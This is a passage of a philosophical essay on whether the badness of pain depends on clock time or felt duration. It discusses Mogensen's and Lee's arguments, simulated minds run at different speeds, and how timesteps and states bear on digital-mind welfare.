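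More frequent frames might reveal peaks of pain that less frequent ones average out. If a pain twice as intense is more than twice as bad, the peaks would make the experience worse. For example, if badness is the square of intensity, a pain that spends half its time at 2 and half at 8 has an average badness of 34, but the same pain blurred into a steady 5 has a badness of 25. This explanation doesn't apply to a pain of constant intensity.

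Mogensen's other suggestion, which uses the retentional model, is that pain may consist of very brief experiences with unconscious gaps between them. Each experience presents the body over a stretch of time that has just passed, and these stretches overlap, so the person would be aware of continuous pain. When time seems slower, the experiences might come closer together, with less unconscious time between them. If each experience lasts x milliseconds and each gap y milliseconds, closing the gaps can multiply the pain by at most 1 + y/x. With experiences of 10 ms and gaps of 40 ms, the pain could become up to five times worse, far less than the million times that some people expect for a digital mind running a million times faster than a brain.

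On this account, the pain gets worse because it fills more clock time, so clock duration is still what matters. Mogensen admits that a better account of felt duration may exist, and he presents his argument as a challenge to anyone who believes in one. In the 2023 working-paper version of *Welfare and Felt Duration*, he also gives some credence to the possibility that neither kind of duration matters fundamentally. Longer pains would then be worse because of some other property they usually have.

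### A simulation at different speeds

Many people think felt duration must matter because of cases like this one. Tiny probes record all the activity in Simone's nervous system throughout her life, and engineers later simulate it on machines of different speeds. One simulation finishes in less than an hour and another takes decades. Every run performs the same computations and, if computation is enough for consciousness, produces the same experiences. If those experiences make the lives equally good, clock time can't be the right measure.

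Mogensen doesn't think we should accept that the lives are equally good. He considers the argument that they must be, because the simulated people couldn't tell their experiences apart. But comparing two experiences requires deciding which moments of one correspond to which moments of the other. Matched by the clock, the experiences of a fast and a slow Simone are very different, while matching them by subjective time assumes that subjective time is what matters.

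Mogensen imagines a mind with a specious present of a few milliseconds and no other memory, and compares 1 second of constant pain in that mind with 2 seconds of the same pain. Each time t in the shorter pain can be paired with the time 2t in the longer one, and the subject couldn't tell the paired moments apart. If any such one-to-one pairing is enough to make two experiences indistinguishable, these two pains are indistinguishable, but the longer one is surely worse.

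This counterexample depends on continuous time. In a mind with 1 ms steps, which is not Mogensen's example, one second of pain contains 1,000 states and two seconds contain 2,000, so the states can't be paired one to one. Two runs of Simone's simulation at different speeds contain the same states in the same order, so their states pair off exactly. For a mind that runs in steps, the pairing test therefore treats Simone's lives as equivalent without treating one second of pain as equivalent to two. Mogensen can still say that a slower machine makes each state last longer and so causes more pain, but the counterexample doesn't show that.

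Another argument is that an abstract model of computation specifies a sequence of configurations, but not how long the machine spends in each. If the mind is computation of that kind, speed should make no difference to it. Mogensen answers that this is a well-known limitation of such models, since conscious experience takes place in time and a complete account must include time. That is a good reason to think the models are incomplete, but it doesn't show that a slower run contains more suffering.

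In an online discussion of the working paper, one reader suggested that a digital mind's experience could be a sum of discrete experiences instead of an integral over continuous time. The machine's speed would then not affect the total, because every run would contain the same experiences. Mogensen answered that discrete experiences can still take time. Even if physical time is made up of indivisible units, a single experience could last for more or fewer of them, depending on the machine's speed.

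Another reader pointed out that lowering a processor's clock speed lengthens the delay between operations without slowing the signals themselves. If those delays are like periods of unconsciousness, a slower run might contain no more clock time filled with pain than a faster one. This would suit the view that experiences belong to updates and that nothing happens in the pauses between them. Readers also pointed out that any finite number of experiences with no duration would add up to zero clock time, however painful they were, so we would have to count the experiences instead of adding up their durations. Lee avoids this result because his atoms last a short time.

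### Content, number of states and clock time

In people, longer pains usually involve more of everything that might make them worse, so we can't learn from our ordinary judgments what to measure. In a digital mind, an engineer can vary three quantities separately. The next table describes the same one-second pain on different machines. Its third column counts only the states during the pain.

| Timestep and time per update | Pain represented, counted once | States during the pain | Clock time |
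|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms steps, 10 ms per update | 1 s | 1,000 | 10 s |
| 1 ms steps, 0.1 ms per update | 1 s | 1,000 | 0.1 s |
| 0.1 ms steps, 0.1 ms per update | 1 s | 10,000 | 1 s |

The distinction between simulated time and clock time arises on every model, but on the retentional model the number of states might also matter in its own right. A retentional theorist who believes that each state carries a complete experience would count more experiences when shorter timesteps produce more states, while an extensional theorist would say that shorter timesteps only divide the same experience more finely.

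An example in Lee's *Subjective Duration* (2013) shows why the choice between these quantities matters. You must choose between two pains of the same intensity, each lasting an hour by the clock. During one of them, all the processing in your brain will run at twice its normal speed, so the hour will be subjectively like two ordinary hours of pain. Lee thinks the commonsense choice is the hour at normal speed. Mogensen's argument implies that the faster processing gives you no reason to choose that way unless it also changes the pain's intensity or how much of the hour the pain fills.

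Lee doubts that common sense has a sound basis here. He argues that longer stretches of experience have no felt duration of their own, only a length that they seem in retrospect to have had. Mogensen quotes him as writing that "only atoms have intrinsic felt duration". Lee accepts the uncomfortable result that there is no straightforward way to say how much pain a longer stretch contains.

Mogensen replies in the working paper that we can find the felt duration of a long stretch by adding up the felt durations of its parts. He asks us to imagine a mind that remembers nothing from even a second ago. Two minutes of pain would not feel longer to it than one minute, but they would surely be worse, and adding up the parts explains why. In a retentional mind, however, the contents of the parts overlap. If we add their felt durations, one second of pain counts as 500 seconds, or 5,000 with a shorter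 timestep. To get back to one second, we need a rule for the overlaps, and the right rule depends on whether the pain in the earlier part of each window still hurts.
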